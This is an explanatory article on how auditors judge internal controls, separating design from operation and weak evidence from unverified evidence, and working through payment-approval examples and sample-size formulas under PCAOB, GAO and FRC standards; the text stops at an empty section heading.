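# How auditors rate controls when the evidence is weak or unverified

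## Two separate questions about every control

A control is a measure meant to prevent a specified harm or error, or to detect it in time to correct it. Examples include a locked cash drawer, the monthly comparison of a company's books with its bank statement, the pressure valve on a boiler, and the filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI system. Investors, regulators and customers depend on controls they cannot inspect themselves, so they leave the rating to assessors. An assessor has to find out whether the control works and judge how good the evidence for that answer is. These two judgments can differ, because a sound control may leave few records and a control that never stopped anything may leave many.

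### A rule for large payments

Suppose a company requires a second person to approve every payment above $10,000. A clerk enters the payment, and the money stays in the account until a manager has looked at the invoice and released it. This is a preventive control because it acts before the money leaves. If an accountant also checked the bank statement each month for payments that nobody had approved, that would be a detective control. It would help only if the accountant found the payment early enough to recover the money or correct the books.

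The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, sets the standards for controls in federal agencies. In its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the "Green Book", a control consists of policies and procedures. A policy states what people should do, and procedures are the actions that carry it out. Here the sentence about $10,000 is the policy. The hold in the payment software and the manager's review of the invoice are procedures, and without them the policy would not stop any payments.

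A control objective is the specific result that a control is meant to secure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards for US public companies, has auditors evaluate a control against its objective in *AS 2201* (2007). The same control can work well for one objective and poorly for another. A manager's review of an invoice is enough if the company wants to catch typing errors in the amount. If it wants to stop a clerk from paying an invented supplier, the manager also needs a way to confirm that the supplier exists. The review is useless if the clerk and the manager steal together. GAO lists such collusion, along with human error and managers who override the rules, among the reasons why controls can give reasonable assurance but never certainty.

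### Design, implementation and operation

Design effectiveness means that a control would meet its objective if competent people or systems operated it as prescribed. To judge the design of a payment rule, the assessor assumes that people follow the rule and looks for bad payments that would still get through. For example, a clerk could split an $18,000 invoice into two payments of $9,000 without breaking the rule, and both payments would go out without approval. That is a deficiency, a flaw in a control's design or operation that can let errors through. GAO recognises a deficiency in design when a necessary control is missing or when an existing control would not meet its objective even if it operated exactly as designed.

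Implementation means that the company has put the rule in place. It fails if, for example, the directors adopted the rule in January without telling the branch office, or the hold in the payment software is still switched off. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* describes a similar case, an agency that had a policy on cost estimates but never communicated it to the offices responsible for following it. The PCAOB tests only for design and operation, so under its rules an auditor would have to record a payment rule that was written but never put in place as either a missing control or one that does not operate.

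Did people follow the rule all year? Operating effectiveness means that the control has in fact worked as designed over the period in question. GAO has assessors look at when the control was in use, how consistently, by whom or by what means, and whether in the way its designers intended. These catch different lapses:

- The manager approved everything until August, then went on leave, and nobody took her place.
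- She checked payments to unfamiliar suppliers and waved the others through.
- She gave the clerk her password.
- She released every payment herself but never opened an invoice.

In the last two cases, the software log may look the same as it would at a company where the manager did her work. If the company replaced paper signatures with the software hold in July, and the two arrangements differ substantially, GAO also requires a separate evaluation of each.

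Assessors use the term "test of controls" for a procedure that gathers evidence on how a control operates, and "deviation" for a tested instance in which the control did not operate as designed. The PCAOB allows an auditor to find a control effective despite some deviations, on the ground that controls do not provide absolute assurance.

Under the GAO standards, a badly designed control cannot be implemented effectively, and one that is badly designed or implemented cannot operate effectively, however faithfully people carry it out. But good design does not show that people follow the control, so even a well-written payment rule gives no reason to believe that the manager opened the invoices.

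### Weak evidence and unverified evidence

An assessor can form a fair view of the payment rule's design in a morning by reading it and following one invoice through the software. That doesn't show whether the manager did her work on the other 600 payments of the year, so each question needs its own evidence. Graduate School USA's *Government Standards for Auditing Internal Controls* summarises US government auditing standards as requiring auditors to assess whether significant controls are properly designed, implemented and operated, and also to plan to obtain sufficient, appropriate evidence for that assessment. The PCAOB asks for more evidence as the risk associated with a control rises. That risk combines the chance that the control is ineffective with the chance that a serious weakness would result.

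Evidence is weak if it is about as likely to appear when the control fails as when it works. A manager's initials on every payment form are weak evidence, for example, because a manager who signs the forms without reading them leaves the same initials. A year without a known theft is often weak evidence too, because perhaps nobody tried to steal anything. The PCAOB accordingly judges the severity of a deficiency by whether there is a reasonable possibility that an error will get through, not by whether one already has.

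Unverified evidence is information whose accuracy, completeness or authenticity the assessor has not checked. Suppose the company sends a spreadsheet listing eleven payments the manager refused, each with a reason, such as a duplicate invoice, a wrong amount or an unknown supplier. If the list is genuine, it is good evidence that the manager reads the invoices. But anyone could have typed it, so until the assessor has traced its entries to the payment system's records or confirmed them with the suppliers, its value depends on the honesty of whoever sent it.

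Invented figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that the manager reads the invoices and that she does not. Suppose also that a complete set of initials turns up at 95% of companies where managers read invoices and at 90% of companies where they do not. If the assessor finds a complete set, the estimated probability that this manager reads invoices should rise from 50% to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%.

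Suppose a genuine list of refused payments turns up at 60 of 100 companies where managers read invoices, and at 3 of 100 where they do not. A list that the assessor knows to be genuine raises the probability that managers read invoices from 50% to 60/(60 + 3), or about 95%. If the assessor has not checked the list, it might be forged. Suppose somebody would forge one for the assessment at another 37 of the 100 companies where managers do not read invoices, and ignore forgery at the other companies for simplicity. A list would then turn up at 40 of the 100 companies where managers do not read invoices, so an unchecked list raises the probability only to 60/(60 + 40), or 60%.

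So the mere possibility of forgery can make strong evidence nearly as uninformative as the initials, and a check on authenticity can restore its strength. Such a check would not help with the initials, because even if an expert certified every one of them, the assessor would still not know whether the manager had read anything.

### Four states behind one grade

The operation of the payment rule can be in any of four states when the assessor writes the report. The same states apply to its design, though an untested design is less common because reading the rule takes little effort.

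| State | What the assessor has | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to work | Checked a sample of payments against invoices and suppliers' records, and found that the manager had caught the wrong ones | Rely on the rule and test it again next year |
| Shown to fail | Found several large payments that left without approval | Repair the rule or its supervision, and look for bad payments |
| Not tested | Read the rule but looked at no payments | Test it, if anything depends on it |
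| Tested, with evidence too weak to decide | Inspected a sample of forms, all with initials, and found no sign of whether anyone had read the invoices | Look for a different kind of evidence |

A single grade such as "partly effective", or three out of five, could stand for any of the last three rows, so a board cannot tell from it whether to replace the manager, send in testers or ask for better records. The grade may also describe neither the design nor the operation, because it averages a very good design with an operation that nobody has looked at.

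The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. A few large payments made without approval can be enough to show that the approval rule isn't working, but an auditor who finds a few properly approved payments still hasn't examined most of the year.

An auditor can have a legitimate reason to mark a control "not tested". Under the PCAOB standard, auditors need not test a control if its failure could not lead to a material error (one large enough to matter to readers of the accounts), or if it duplicates another control and the duplication is not itself an objective. But if a control is untested because the company restricted the auditor's work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

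The last row of the table is the easiest to misread. The file contains forty forms with a tick beside each, so a hurried reader will think the control passed. More forms of the same kind won't settle much. The assessor would do better to talk to suppliers whose invoices the manager should have queried, or to compare when the manager opened each invoice with when she released the payment.

### Who asks, and what depends on the answer

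Financial auditors are outside accountants who give an opinion on a company's accounts and, at many US public companies, on its controls. They call the risk that controls fail to prevent or detect a material error control risk. According to the PCAOB, an auditor with enough evidence to assess control risk as low can ordinarily do less of the other work needed for an opinion on the accounts, such as checking individual payments. The credit for a control is the amount by which an assessor lowers the assessed risk because of that control. When a payment rule does not work, bad payments get past the manager, and an auditor who has given the rule credit also checks fewer payments.

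Internal auditors work for the organisation and report to its managers and board, who need to know what to repair. Answering the two questions separately helps them send each problem to the right person. A fault in the design goes to whoever writes the rules, a fault in implementation to whoever installs the software or informs the branches, and a fault in operation to the manager's supervisor. If the problem is the evidence, the assessor has more work to do before anyone else acts. GAO's *The Green Book* lists programme managers, compliance officers and the staff of inspectors general as other possible users of its standards in the US government.

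Assessors in other fields ask much the same questions about different systems. Security assessors ask whether the restrictions on a computer system are sound enough for it to hold sensitive data. Safety regulators decide whether a plant or a railway may run, often based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Assessors of AI systems examine safeguards, which are controls on an AI system such as request filters, monitors and access restrictions. Their findings can affect whether a developer releases a model and to whom.

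### The origin of the control audit in US law

The present US rules date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's management to report each year on whether its controls over financial reporting are effective, and the company's auditor to attest to that report. The PCAOB adopted Auditing Standard No. 2 for this purpose on March 9, 2004. Its text, published in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) notice *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), already separates deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. The auditor's objective under that standard was to give an opinion on management's assessment. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 5*, now numbered AS 2201, replaced it in 2007, and its objective is an opinion on the controls themselves. Fewer companies may need such an audit in future.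 Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* reports that in May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt companies that, by its own estimate, make up about 81% of reporting companies but only about 6.5% of public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. In a comment letter to the SEC, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) opposed adopting the proposal in its current form. The proposal was not yet final in November, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026).

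## Rating the design before testing the operation

Auditors judge a control's design before testing its operation, because the second test is useful only if the control could work. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, auditors assume that the people who run the control have the necessary authority and competence, then decide whether it would meet its objective and could prevent or detect material errors or fraud. If a manager is supposed to review invoices before payment, for example, auditors assess whether her review would stop bad payments. They do not yet need evidence that she opens the invoices.

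### From the objective to the point of control

Rating the design starts with the objective, which has to name the result the company wants. For the payment rule, the objective could be that the company pays no bill above $10,000 until someone other than the clerk who entered it has confirmed that the company owes the money. If a clerk pays an $18,000 invoice in two halves without that confirmation, the objective is not met. If the objective only restated the rule, as "a second person approves every payment above $10,000", the same payments would not breach it, because each is below $10,000.

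Next the assessor asks, as the PCAOB suggests, "what could go wrong?" A useful answer describes how the error would happen. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), which is staff guidance, not a rule, gives the example of an auditor who names overstated revenue as a risk without working out how it might occur. That auditor has no sound basis for choosing which controls to test. In the payment case, a clerk could invent a supplier, enter a genuine invoice twice, replace a supplier's bank details with his own, or split a bill.

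In its guide to auditing purchase cards, which federal employees use to buy supplies, GAO recommends listing such risks beside the controls that address them. One control may address several risks and one risk may need several controls, so counting controls doesn't show whether they cover the risks. One risk in GAO's example is that equipment goes missing after an agency buys it. Three controls relate to that risk: an independent check of the delivery, the cardholder's reconciliation of the bill, and a review by an approving official. GAO still rates the design inadequate because none of the three gives reasonable assurance that anyone enters the equipment in the property records.

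The assessor then finds the point in the process where the control acts. In the example company, the clerk enters the payment, the software compares the amount with $10,000, and the manager sees only the payments the software holds. She never sees a payment of $9,000 or an error that enters later, such as a change to the bank details after she has released the money.

The auditor still has to judge whether the control would catch the error at that point. Under *ISA (UK) 315* (2020), the UK Financial Reporting Council's version of the international standard on risk assessment, auditors consider whether a control, alone or together with other controls, can prevent material errors or detect and correct them. Suppose the written procedure requires the manager only to compare the amount on the screen with the amount on the invoice. She would follow it fully and still release an $18,000 payment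 to an invented supplier.

### Following one transaction

Assessors usually gather the facts for this judgment in a walkthrough. Using the same documents and systems as the staff, the auditor follows a transaction from its origin through the company's processes and software until it appears in the financial records. The PCAOB considers a walkthrough ordinarily sufficient for evaluating design if the auditor questions staff, observes the work and inspects documents.

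An assessor might pick a $14,000 invoice for office furniture, watch the clerk enter it, see the software hold it, sit beside the manager while she checks it against the order, and find the payment in the ledger. Every step works, but the assessor would not learn from this invoice that clerks can split payments. The assessor is more likely to discover that flaw by talking to staff. The PCAOB has auditors ask staff what the procedures require of them, with questions that go beyond the single transaction. Here the assessor could ask what the clerk does when a supplier wants its money in two instalments. His answer would expose the flaw if he enters two payments and neither goes to the manager.

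Some walkthroughs are too thin to find anything of the kind. PCAOB inspectors found firms that only asked and observed enough to confirm that the process had not changed significantly, and others that relied on what they knew from earlier years. Confirming that a process has not changed does not reveal a flaw that was already there.

### Choices that decide whether a design is good enough

A control's precision is the size and kind of error it can detect. Suppose an accountant compares the company's total spending with its budget each month and investigates any difference above $25,000. A clerk who pays two false invoices of $9,000 each month adds $18,000 to the total. If other spending is on budget, the accountant never investigates, and the clerk takes $216,000 in a year. The accountant would catch the clerk in the first month by comparing each supplier's monthly total with the company's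 orders and querying any difference above $500.

The two reviews differ in level of detail and in the threshold for investigation, two of the factors on the PCAOB staff's list. The others are whether the reviewer is looking for errors or merely explaining differences, how consistently the review is done, how directly it relates to the error in question, and how predictable the right figure is. Comparing a branch's wages with last year's may work because wages are fairly predictable. The same comparison may fail for accounts that are complex or hard to forecast. On directness, the FRC gives the example that a sales manager's review of a regional sales summary may be less effective at finding unrecorded sales than matching shipping documents with bills.

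Whether a control should prevent an error or detect it depends on the objective. The NC Treasurer's *Examples of Circumstances That May Be Deficiencies, Significant Deficiencies, or Material Weaknesses*, a list based on a US auditing standard, describes a company that attaches security tags to its stock and counts it regularly. If the tags fail, thieves can take goods, but a timely count still corrects the accounts. The count is enough for an auditor of the accounts, but not for an owner who wants to prevent theft. A control that detects errors also has to run often enough to find them before they do serious damage.

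Many controls depend on others. The manager's review depends on software that applies the right limit and on a complete list of held payments. If an auditor tests a review that relies on a system report, the PCAOB staff expect the auditor to test the controls over that report too, but inspectors found firms that had not done so.

When rating the design, the assessor assumes a competent operator, and so has to know what competence the job takes. Someone who is supposed to spot invented suppliers needs access to the orders and enough standing to refuse an invoice that a director wants paid. Auditors' guidance differs on how to classify a lack of skill. The PCAOB calls it a deficiency in operation when the person performing a control lacks the necessary authority or competence, whereas NC Treasurer lists staff unqualified for their work under design. A workable division is to fault the design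 when the rule gives the job to a post whose holders could not normally do it, and the operation when a particular holder falls short.

Finally, the auditor considers whether one person can get round the control alone. If the finance director has the administrator password for the payment software, he can switch off the hold, send a payment and switch the hold back on. No design removes this risk entirely, but sending an automatic record of such changes straight to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, would make them harder to hide. Small companies often have too few staff to divide the work. The FRC accepts that an owner who runs the business may make up for this by watching it closely, but warns that a single dominant person can override the controls.

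### Deficiencies in design and in operation

Like GAO, the PCAOB says a design deficiency exists when a control is missing or would not meet its objective even if it ran as designed. The payment rule has such a deficiency because the software checks each payment separately and nobody adds up the payments on a bill. An operating deficiency exists when the design is sound but people or systems do not follow it in practice, or the person running the control lacks the authority or skill to do it well. NC Treasurer's example is a purchasing process in which two people must authorise large payments but this dual authorisation fails in practice.

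If the manager at the example company released payments without reading the invoices, the company would have to fix both the software and the supervision. Better supervision alone would still leave her unaware of the split bills.

Some invented figures show how the two ratings combine. Suppose the manager would stop 95% of bad bills above $10,000 if she checked every one as prescribed, and that every bill she does not check gets through. If she properly checks a share *q* of the bad bills, she stops 0.95 × *q* of them, so checking half would stop 47.5%. A good design rating supports only the 95% figure, the most the control could stop. The assessor does not yet know *q*, so the rating is conditional on the manager doing the checks. GAO warns against relying on any system of control, however well designed, unless its activities are in place and working.

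Now suppose dishonest clerks split four in ten of the bad bills. Only the other six in ten reach the manager, so even if she is perfectly diligent, she stops only 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%, of the total. An assessor could confirm that she approved every payment above $10,000 and still learn nothing about the split bills. The FRC sees "no benefit in testing" the operation of a control when its design or implementation is ineffective.

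GAO generally considers it inappropriate to test the operation of controls that are ineffective or missing, but it lets auditors decide case by case whether to test weak ones. In its example of the missing equipment, interviews and walkthroughs showed that some units were trying to keep track of equipment without a formal control. The auditor therefore examines every equipment purchase in the sample to find out how much protection these efforts gave in practice.

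### How design ratings go wrong

A common mistake is to accept a written policy as the whole control. An assessor reads in the company manual that "all large payments require a second approval" and records the control as well designed. The FRC does count policies as controls, so the assessor can record this one as a control, but can't rate its design without knowing who acts, on which payments, and how. AS 2201 has no separate rating for implementation, but the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, on assessing risks, has auditors determine whether a control exists and whether the company is using it. They can do this during the same walkthrough.

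The word "review" causes a similar problem. From the statement "the finance manager reviews supplier payments monthly", an assessor cannot tell whether a false payment of $9,000 would attract attention. PCAOB staff list what an auditor needs to understand about such a review:

- the errors it is meant to address
- its precision, including the threshold for investigation
- the steps for investigating and resolving differences
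- the competence and authority of the reviewer
- how often it takes place
- the information the reviewer uses

If the company cannot supply these details, the assessor has no basis for a good rating. A signature alone adds little or no evidence. PCAOB inspectors often cited firms for testing management reviews too lightly. In their 2010 inspections, they found that 46 of 309 audits lacked sufficient evidence for the opinion on controls, though that count includes other kinds of failure.

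A successful walkthrough may also be too little evidence to rate a whole year's operation. If the manager skips one payment in five, an invoice picked at random still has an 80% chance of being one she checked, and she will probably take more care when an assessor is watching. According to the FRC, evidence that a company was using a manual control at one moment is not evidence that it worked at other times in the period. For an automated control, auditors may instead test the general software controls that keep it running consistently. The PCAOB is more flexible and allows that a walkthrough might provide enough evidence of operation, depending on the risk, the auditor's procedures and their results.

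### Rating and repairing the payment rule

Splitting a purchase into smaller ones is a well-known way to get around a spending limit. GAO found numerous split purchases at five related organisations where the limit was $2,500, including $16,000 of furniture for the office of an official who approved purchases. Another organisation approved and paid for 75 purchases from one telecommunications contractor, all close to the limit and worth $164,000 in total, but could not document what it had received. GAO referred that case for criminal investigation.

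Spending just below a limit can also have an innocent explanation. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reported in *$99,999 DHS Contracts Balloon Under Kristi Noem's Directive* on contracts at the US Department of Homeland Security after its secretary required approval for spending above $100,000. The department replied that the contracts were for routine operational needs. An assessor rating a design does not have to settle such a dispute, because the gap exists whether or not anyone has used it.

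The auditor therefore rates the design of the example company's rule as inadequate for the objective of having a second person confirm every bill above $10,000. A monthly check of the bank statement for large payments without approval would not change the rating, since neither half of a split bill needs approval. Instead of testing the manager's approvals, the auditor can search the records for splits. GAO looks for purchases from the same vendor on the same day that together exceed the limit. It groups them by cardholder and also by department, since colleagues may split a purchase between them. The auditor can follow up on the matches but cannot use them to estimate how common splitting is.

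The company could fix the rule by having the software add up all payments to a supplier over the past 30 days and hold any payment that takes the total above $10,000.

| What could go wrong | Original rule, run as prescribed | Rule with a 30-day total |
|---|---|---|
| A false $18,000 invoice, paid at once | Manager sees it | Manager sees it |
| The same invoice, paid in two halves on one day | Both halves leave | Manager sees the second half |
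| Two false $9,000 invoices from one supplier, a week apart | Both payments leave | Manager sees the second |
| False $9,000 invoices from two invented suppliers | Both payments leave | Both payments leave |

Under the new rule, the software still pays the first half of a split bill, so the manager can only stop the second half and try to recover the first. A clerk with one invented supplier could also take up to $10,000 every 30 days, or about $120,000 a year, without triggering a hold. To prevent that, someone other than the clerk would have to approve each new supplier before the software can pay it.

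The new rule would also hold some legitimate payments. The US Army's purchasing rules, in *Split Purchases*, define a split as the intentional breaking down of a known requirement. A buyer who orders $6,000 of goods on Monday and another $5,000 from the same vendor on Wednesday has not split a purchase if he didn't know about the second request on Monday. The software cannot determine what the buyer knew, so it would hold the $5,000 and the manager would have to find out. For a regular supplier with large monthly bills, it would hold nearly every payment. If the manager has time to check them all, and somebody else controls the supplier list, an assessor could rate the repaired design adequate and record its operation as not tested.

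## Testing whether a control operates: method, timing and number of tests

The example company has repaired its payment rule. The software now holds any payment that takes a supplier's 30-day total above $10,000, and the manager is supposed to check each held payment before she releases it. To find out whether she does, an auditor must choose the type of test, the months to cover and the number of payments to examine. The PCAOB accepts that different combinations of these choices may provide enough evidence about the same control.

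Under *AS 2301*, the PCAOB's standard on auditors' responses to risk, auditors must test a control directly. They may not infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts, since there may have been no false invoices for it to catch. Under the government-wide guidance summarised in GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), auditors of US federal agencies should test a control that is suitably designed and in place thoroughly enough to conclude whether it works.

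### What each kind of test can reveal

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again.

| Test | What the auditor does with the payment rule | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the manager how she checks payments | She describes the rule instead of her habits |
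| Observation | Sits beside her while she releases a batch | She takes more care while somebody is watching |
| Inspection | Reads the software log and her notes on the invoices | She opened the invoices without reading them |
| Re-performance | Compares released payments with the invoices, orders and delivery records | The payments were correct, so her check made no difference |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. A manager who skips her checks has good reason to say she does them, so the auditor would hear much the same answer either way. Questions are still useful because people sometimes admit to problems. If the manager mentions that she has no access to the orders, the auditor knows she can't be doing the check as prescribed.

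Observation covers only the moments when the auditor is present, but it may be the only way to test a control that leaves nothing to inspect afterwards, such as a rule that two employees must open the safe together. In small companies with few formal records, the PCAOB accepts that inquiry combined with other procedures, such as observation, inspection of informal documents or re-performance, may be enough.

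How much an auditor learns from inspecting a document depends on what it records. Initials on a form show very little. A log showing that the manager opened an invoice seven minutes before releasing the payment is better evidence, and an email in which she questions the supplier about the quantity is better still, provided both are genuine.

Re-performance ranks highest, but it is weak when errors are rare. If one held bill in 100 is wrong, a random sample of 45 payments has a 64% chance of containing no wrong bills. In that case, the auditor would agree with every payment the manager released, even if she had released them all unread. To learn more, the auditor could look at payments she refused or, with the directors' permission, submit some invoices with deliberate errors and see whether she stops them. The auditor can test the software hold in the same way, by entering two payments of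 $9,000 to one supplier and checking that the software holds the second.

### Which part of the year the evidence covers

Auditors who rely on a control to reduce their other checks on the accounts must show that it worked for the whole period of reliance. The PCAOB defines this as the period covered by the accounts, or the part of that period, for which the auditor plans to rely on controls. An opinion on the controls themselves, however, concerns a single date, usually the end of the year. For that opinion, the controls must have worked for a long enough period before that date, though this may be less than a year.

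Suppose the company switched on its new rule on October 1 and its year ends on December 31. For the opinion on controls, the auditor can test the new rule and ignore the old one, if three months is long enough to judge how it works. For the accounts, the period of reliance can't start before October, because until then anyone could split a bill, so the auditor has to check payments from January to September in other ways. Any tests of the manager's approvals done in June would cover only the old rule, not the new hold.

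The way a control operates can also change while its written procedure stays the same. The PCAOB's risk factors include changes in the volume or nature of transactions and in the key people who perform a control. A manager who checked ten payments a week carefully may not be able to check forty as carefully, and her successor may check them differently.

In the following year the auditor might test the payments from January to September in October, to spread the work. Such interim tests leave the last three months uncovered. The auditor then has to decide how much further evidence to collect, which depends on:

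- the results of the interim tests and how much evidence they provided
- the length of the remaining period
- the risk in the account and the nature of the control
- any significant changes since the tests
- how heavily the auditor plans to rely on the control

If the same manager is still in charge, the interim tests were clean and the risk is low, the auditor might only need to ask whether anything has changed. For an opinion on controls, the PCAOB allows inquiry alone in that situation because it updates the stronger evidence from the interim tests. If the manager left in November, the auditor would need to test her successor's approvals. Tests closer to the end of the year provide more evidence for an opinion at that date, but so do tests over a longer period, so auditors have to balance the two.

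Results from earlier years can reduce the amount of new testing but cannot replace it. For audits of accounts, the PCAOB requires some evidence from the current year about each control on which the auditor relies. GAO's manual for federal audits once had sections on multiyear testing of controls, but the *Financial Audit Manual* (2020) omits them. Auditors should also vary their tests from year to year. If they always sampled payments from September, the manager could learn to take more care in that month.

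Fully automated controls need less testing because they do not depend on a person who may be tired or absent. Under a method called benchmarking, the auditor tests the software hold once and need not repeat the test in later years if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and still being tested, and the auditor verifies that the hold itself has not changed.

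An unchanged program can still give a different result. The $10,000 limit may sit in a settings table, where an employee could raise it to $100,000 without touching the program. The PCAOB also describes a control that relies on a file containing only positive amounts and stops working once credits appear. The new payment rule could fail in the same way if the software counts a $9,000 credit note as a negative payment, because the supplier's total would fall and another $9,000 could be paid without triggering the control. Auditors therefore have to establish a new baseline from time to time.

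### Calculating the number of tests

Suppose the software holds 600 payments a year and the auditor picks some at random. Before starting, the auditor chooses a tolerable rate, *p*, which is the highest share of deviations at which relying on the control as planned would still be justified. If the manager skips exactly that share of payments, the chance that one randomly chosen payment shows no deviation is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* payments all show none is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

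The auditor wants this chance to be small, because a clean sample from a bad control would be misleading. If the auditor wants confidence *C*, the chance should be no more than 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal gives

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *C*

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*),

which the auditor rounds up to a whole number.

| Confidence wanted | Tolerable deviation rate | Result of the formula | Tests needed, all without deviation |
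|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 21.9 | 22 |
| 90% | 5% | 44.9 | 45 |
| 95% | 5% | 58.4 | 59 |

Halving the tolerable rate roughly doubles the number of tests, while raising the confidence level from 90% to 95% adds about a third. At 90% confidence, 45 clean tests mean that if the manager skipped 5% or more of payments, a sample of 45 would come back clean at most 10% of the time. They don't mean that there is a 90% probability that she does her job.

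These figures match the guidance auditors use. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, 60 tests without a deviation may be enough when the tolerable rate is 5%. By the formula, a control with a 5% deviation rate would pass 60 tests 4.6% of the time. The PCAOB suggests that auditors who prefer to quantify this risk might accept between 5% and 10%. It also says a tolerable rate of 5% or less might be reasonable if the auditor plans to assess control risk as low and has no other tests of the control, and 10% or more might be reasonable if the auditor plans a higher assessment or has other tests to add.

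Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of the four largest accounting firms and two other international firms. The five firms that gave figures typically planned for no deviations, wanted 90% to 95% confidence and tolerated deviation rates of 5% to 10%. Using tables published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Christensen and colleagues calculated that these choices lead to samples of 22 to 59, which match the smallest and largest in the table above. One firm also reported confidence levels as low as 60% with a tolerable rate of 10%, and the formula then requires only nine tests. Levels below 90% could be for audits that do not include an opinion on controls.

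### What one deviation does to the result

Suppose the auditor tests 45 payments and finds one that the manager released without checking. The best estimate of the deviation rate is 1 in 45, or 2.2%, which looks comfortable beside a tolerable rate of 5%. But the true rate could easily be higher. To find the 90% upper limit, the auditor looks for the rate at which a sample of 45 would show no more than one deviation only 10% of the time:

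(1 − *p*)^45 + 45*p*(1 − *p*)^44 = 0.10

The first term is the chance of no deviations, and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution is about 8.4%, so an auditor who wanted 90% confidence that the rate is below 5% doesn't have it.

For a sample of 60 and a tolerable rate of 5%, the PCAOB gives two or more deviations as an example of a result that may carry too much risk. It gives no example for one deviation. A control with a 5% deviation rate would produce one deviation or none in 60 tests about 19% of the time, so a single deviation already puts the risk above the suggested range of 5% to 10%.

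The firms in the survey disagreed about what to do when a sample contains deviations. Two said that auditors can double the sample and accept the control if they find no more. Another firm rarely does this, because a larger sample will probably contain more deviations. It more often changes its planned checks on the accounts. Auditors can also look for another control that covers the same risk.

Doubling the sample works fairly well in the payment example. One deviation in 90 tests gives a 90% upper limit of about 4.3%, below the tolerable 5%. However, this calculation doesn't account for the control having two chances to pass. A control with a 5% deviation rate has a 9.9% chance of passing the initial 45 tests. If the auditor also accepts one deviation in those tests and none in 45 more, the chance of passing rises to 12.3%.

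Planning for no deviations also means rejecting some fairly good controls. A manager who skips 2% of payments has a 60% chance of at least one deviation in 45 tests. The PCAOB is less worried about this mistake, because the auditor then does extra work that would ordinarily lead to the right conclusion. Relying on a control that doesn't work is more serious, because an error in the accounts may go unnoticed.

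### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the auditor selects payments at random. Many auditors instead use haphazard selection, picking items without a system while trying to avoid bias. The standards permit this, but people are not very good at avoiding bias, and an auditor may skip thick files or the last page of a list without noticing. Five of the firms in the survey allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, and only one reported requiring a larger sample to compensate.

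Random selection doesn't help if the list leaves out payments where the control could have failed. A sample of payments that the manager released cannot include one that the software failed to hold. To test the hold, the auditor has to sample from all the payments that left the bank account. If the auditor cannot find the invoice for a selected payment, or test the payment in another way, PCAOB standards say the auditor should ordinarily count it as a deviation. Otherwise, the company could improve its result by losing the records of payments where the control failed.

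The formula also treats all the payments as one population. Suppose head office handles 500 of the 600 payments and checks every one, while the branch office handles 100 and fails to check 20. The overall deviation rate is 3.3%, so an auditor would be right to conclude that it is below 5%. But one in five of the branch's payments goes unchecked. If the branch matters on its own, the auditor needs a separate sample of its payments.

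The last assumption is that the rate stays constant. With a random sample from the whole year, the auditor can estimate that year's average rate even if the manager's habits changed. But if the sample stops in September, applying the result to December assumes that she carried on as before. Even a full-year sample can miss a short lapse. If the manager takes two weeks off and nobody checks payments while she is away, about 4% of the year's payments go unchecked, and 45 random tests have a 17% chance of missing them all. A clerk who knows her holiday dates could submit every false invoice during those two weeks.

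The formula doesn't suit controls that run only a few times a year. If the accountant missed one of the twelve monthly comparisons with the bank statement, an auditor who picks three months at random has a 75% chance of not noticing.

A larger sample reduces only the risk that the sample differs from the whole list. It can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing, such as one that only looks for initials.

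### Riskier controls need more evidence

An auditor should base the confidence level and the tolerable rate on the risk associated with the control. The PCAOB lists many factors that affect this risk, such as a history of errors in the account, how often the control runs, how much judgment it takes, how far it depends on other controls and how competent its operator is. An automated hold is generally less risky than a manager's review if the general software controls are effective.

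An auditor who starts with more doubt about a control needs more tests, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a good manager skips the control on 1% of payments and a bad manager skips it on 10%. A good manager has an 80% chance of passing 22 tests without a deviation, and a bad manager has a 9.8% chance. If the auditor initially sees a 10% chance that the manager is bad, 22 clean tests reduce it to about 1.35%. If the manager is new and the account has a history of errors, the auditor might start at 50%. The same 22 tests then reduce the chance to only 11%, and it takes about 45 clean tests to reach 1.35%.

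How much suspicion an auditor can accept depends on the possible harm. A suspicion of 11% might be acceptable if the manager approves office supplies, but not if she approves payments large enough to distort the accounts. The PCAOB also asks for more persuasive evidence the more the auditor relies on a control, because the auditor then does less other work that could catch a mistake.

### Why auditors tolerate some deviations

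A tolerable rate of 5% would allow the manager in the example to skip 30 of the 600 payments, but a skipped check does harm only when the bill is wrong. If one bill in 100 is wrong and the manager skips payments at random, the 30 unchecked payments contain an average of 0.3 wrong bills, or about one every three years. The PCAOB likewise notes that a payment without evidence of approval may still be proper. Auditors also do some direct checks on every significant account, however well the controls perform.

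This reasoning fails if false bills tend to coincide with skipped checks, as they would if the clerk waited for the manager's holiday to submit them. Auditors therefore look at the cause of each deviation as well as the number of deviations. If the manager didn't check a payment because she was ill, the auditor can reasonably treat it as an ordinary lapse. But if she gave the clerk her password, one deviation may mean that the clerk could have approved anything all year, and the 2.2% estimate is no longer much use.

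### Failures too rare to find by testing

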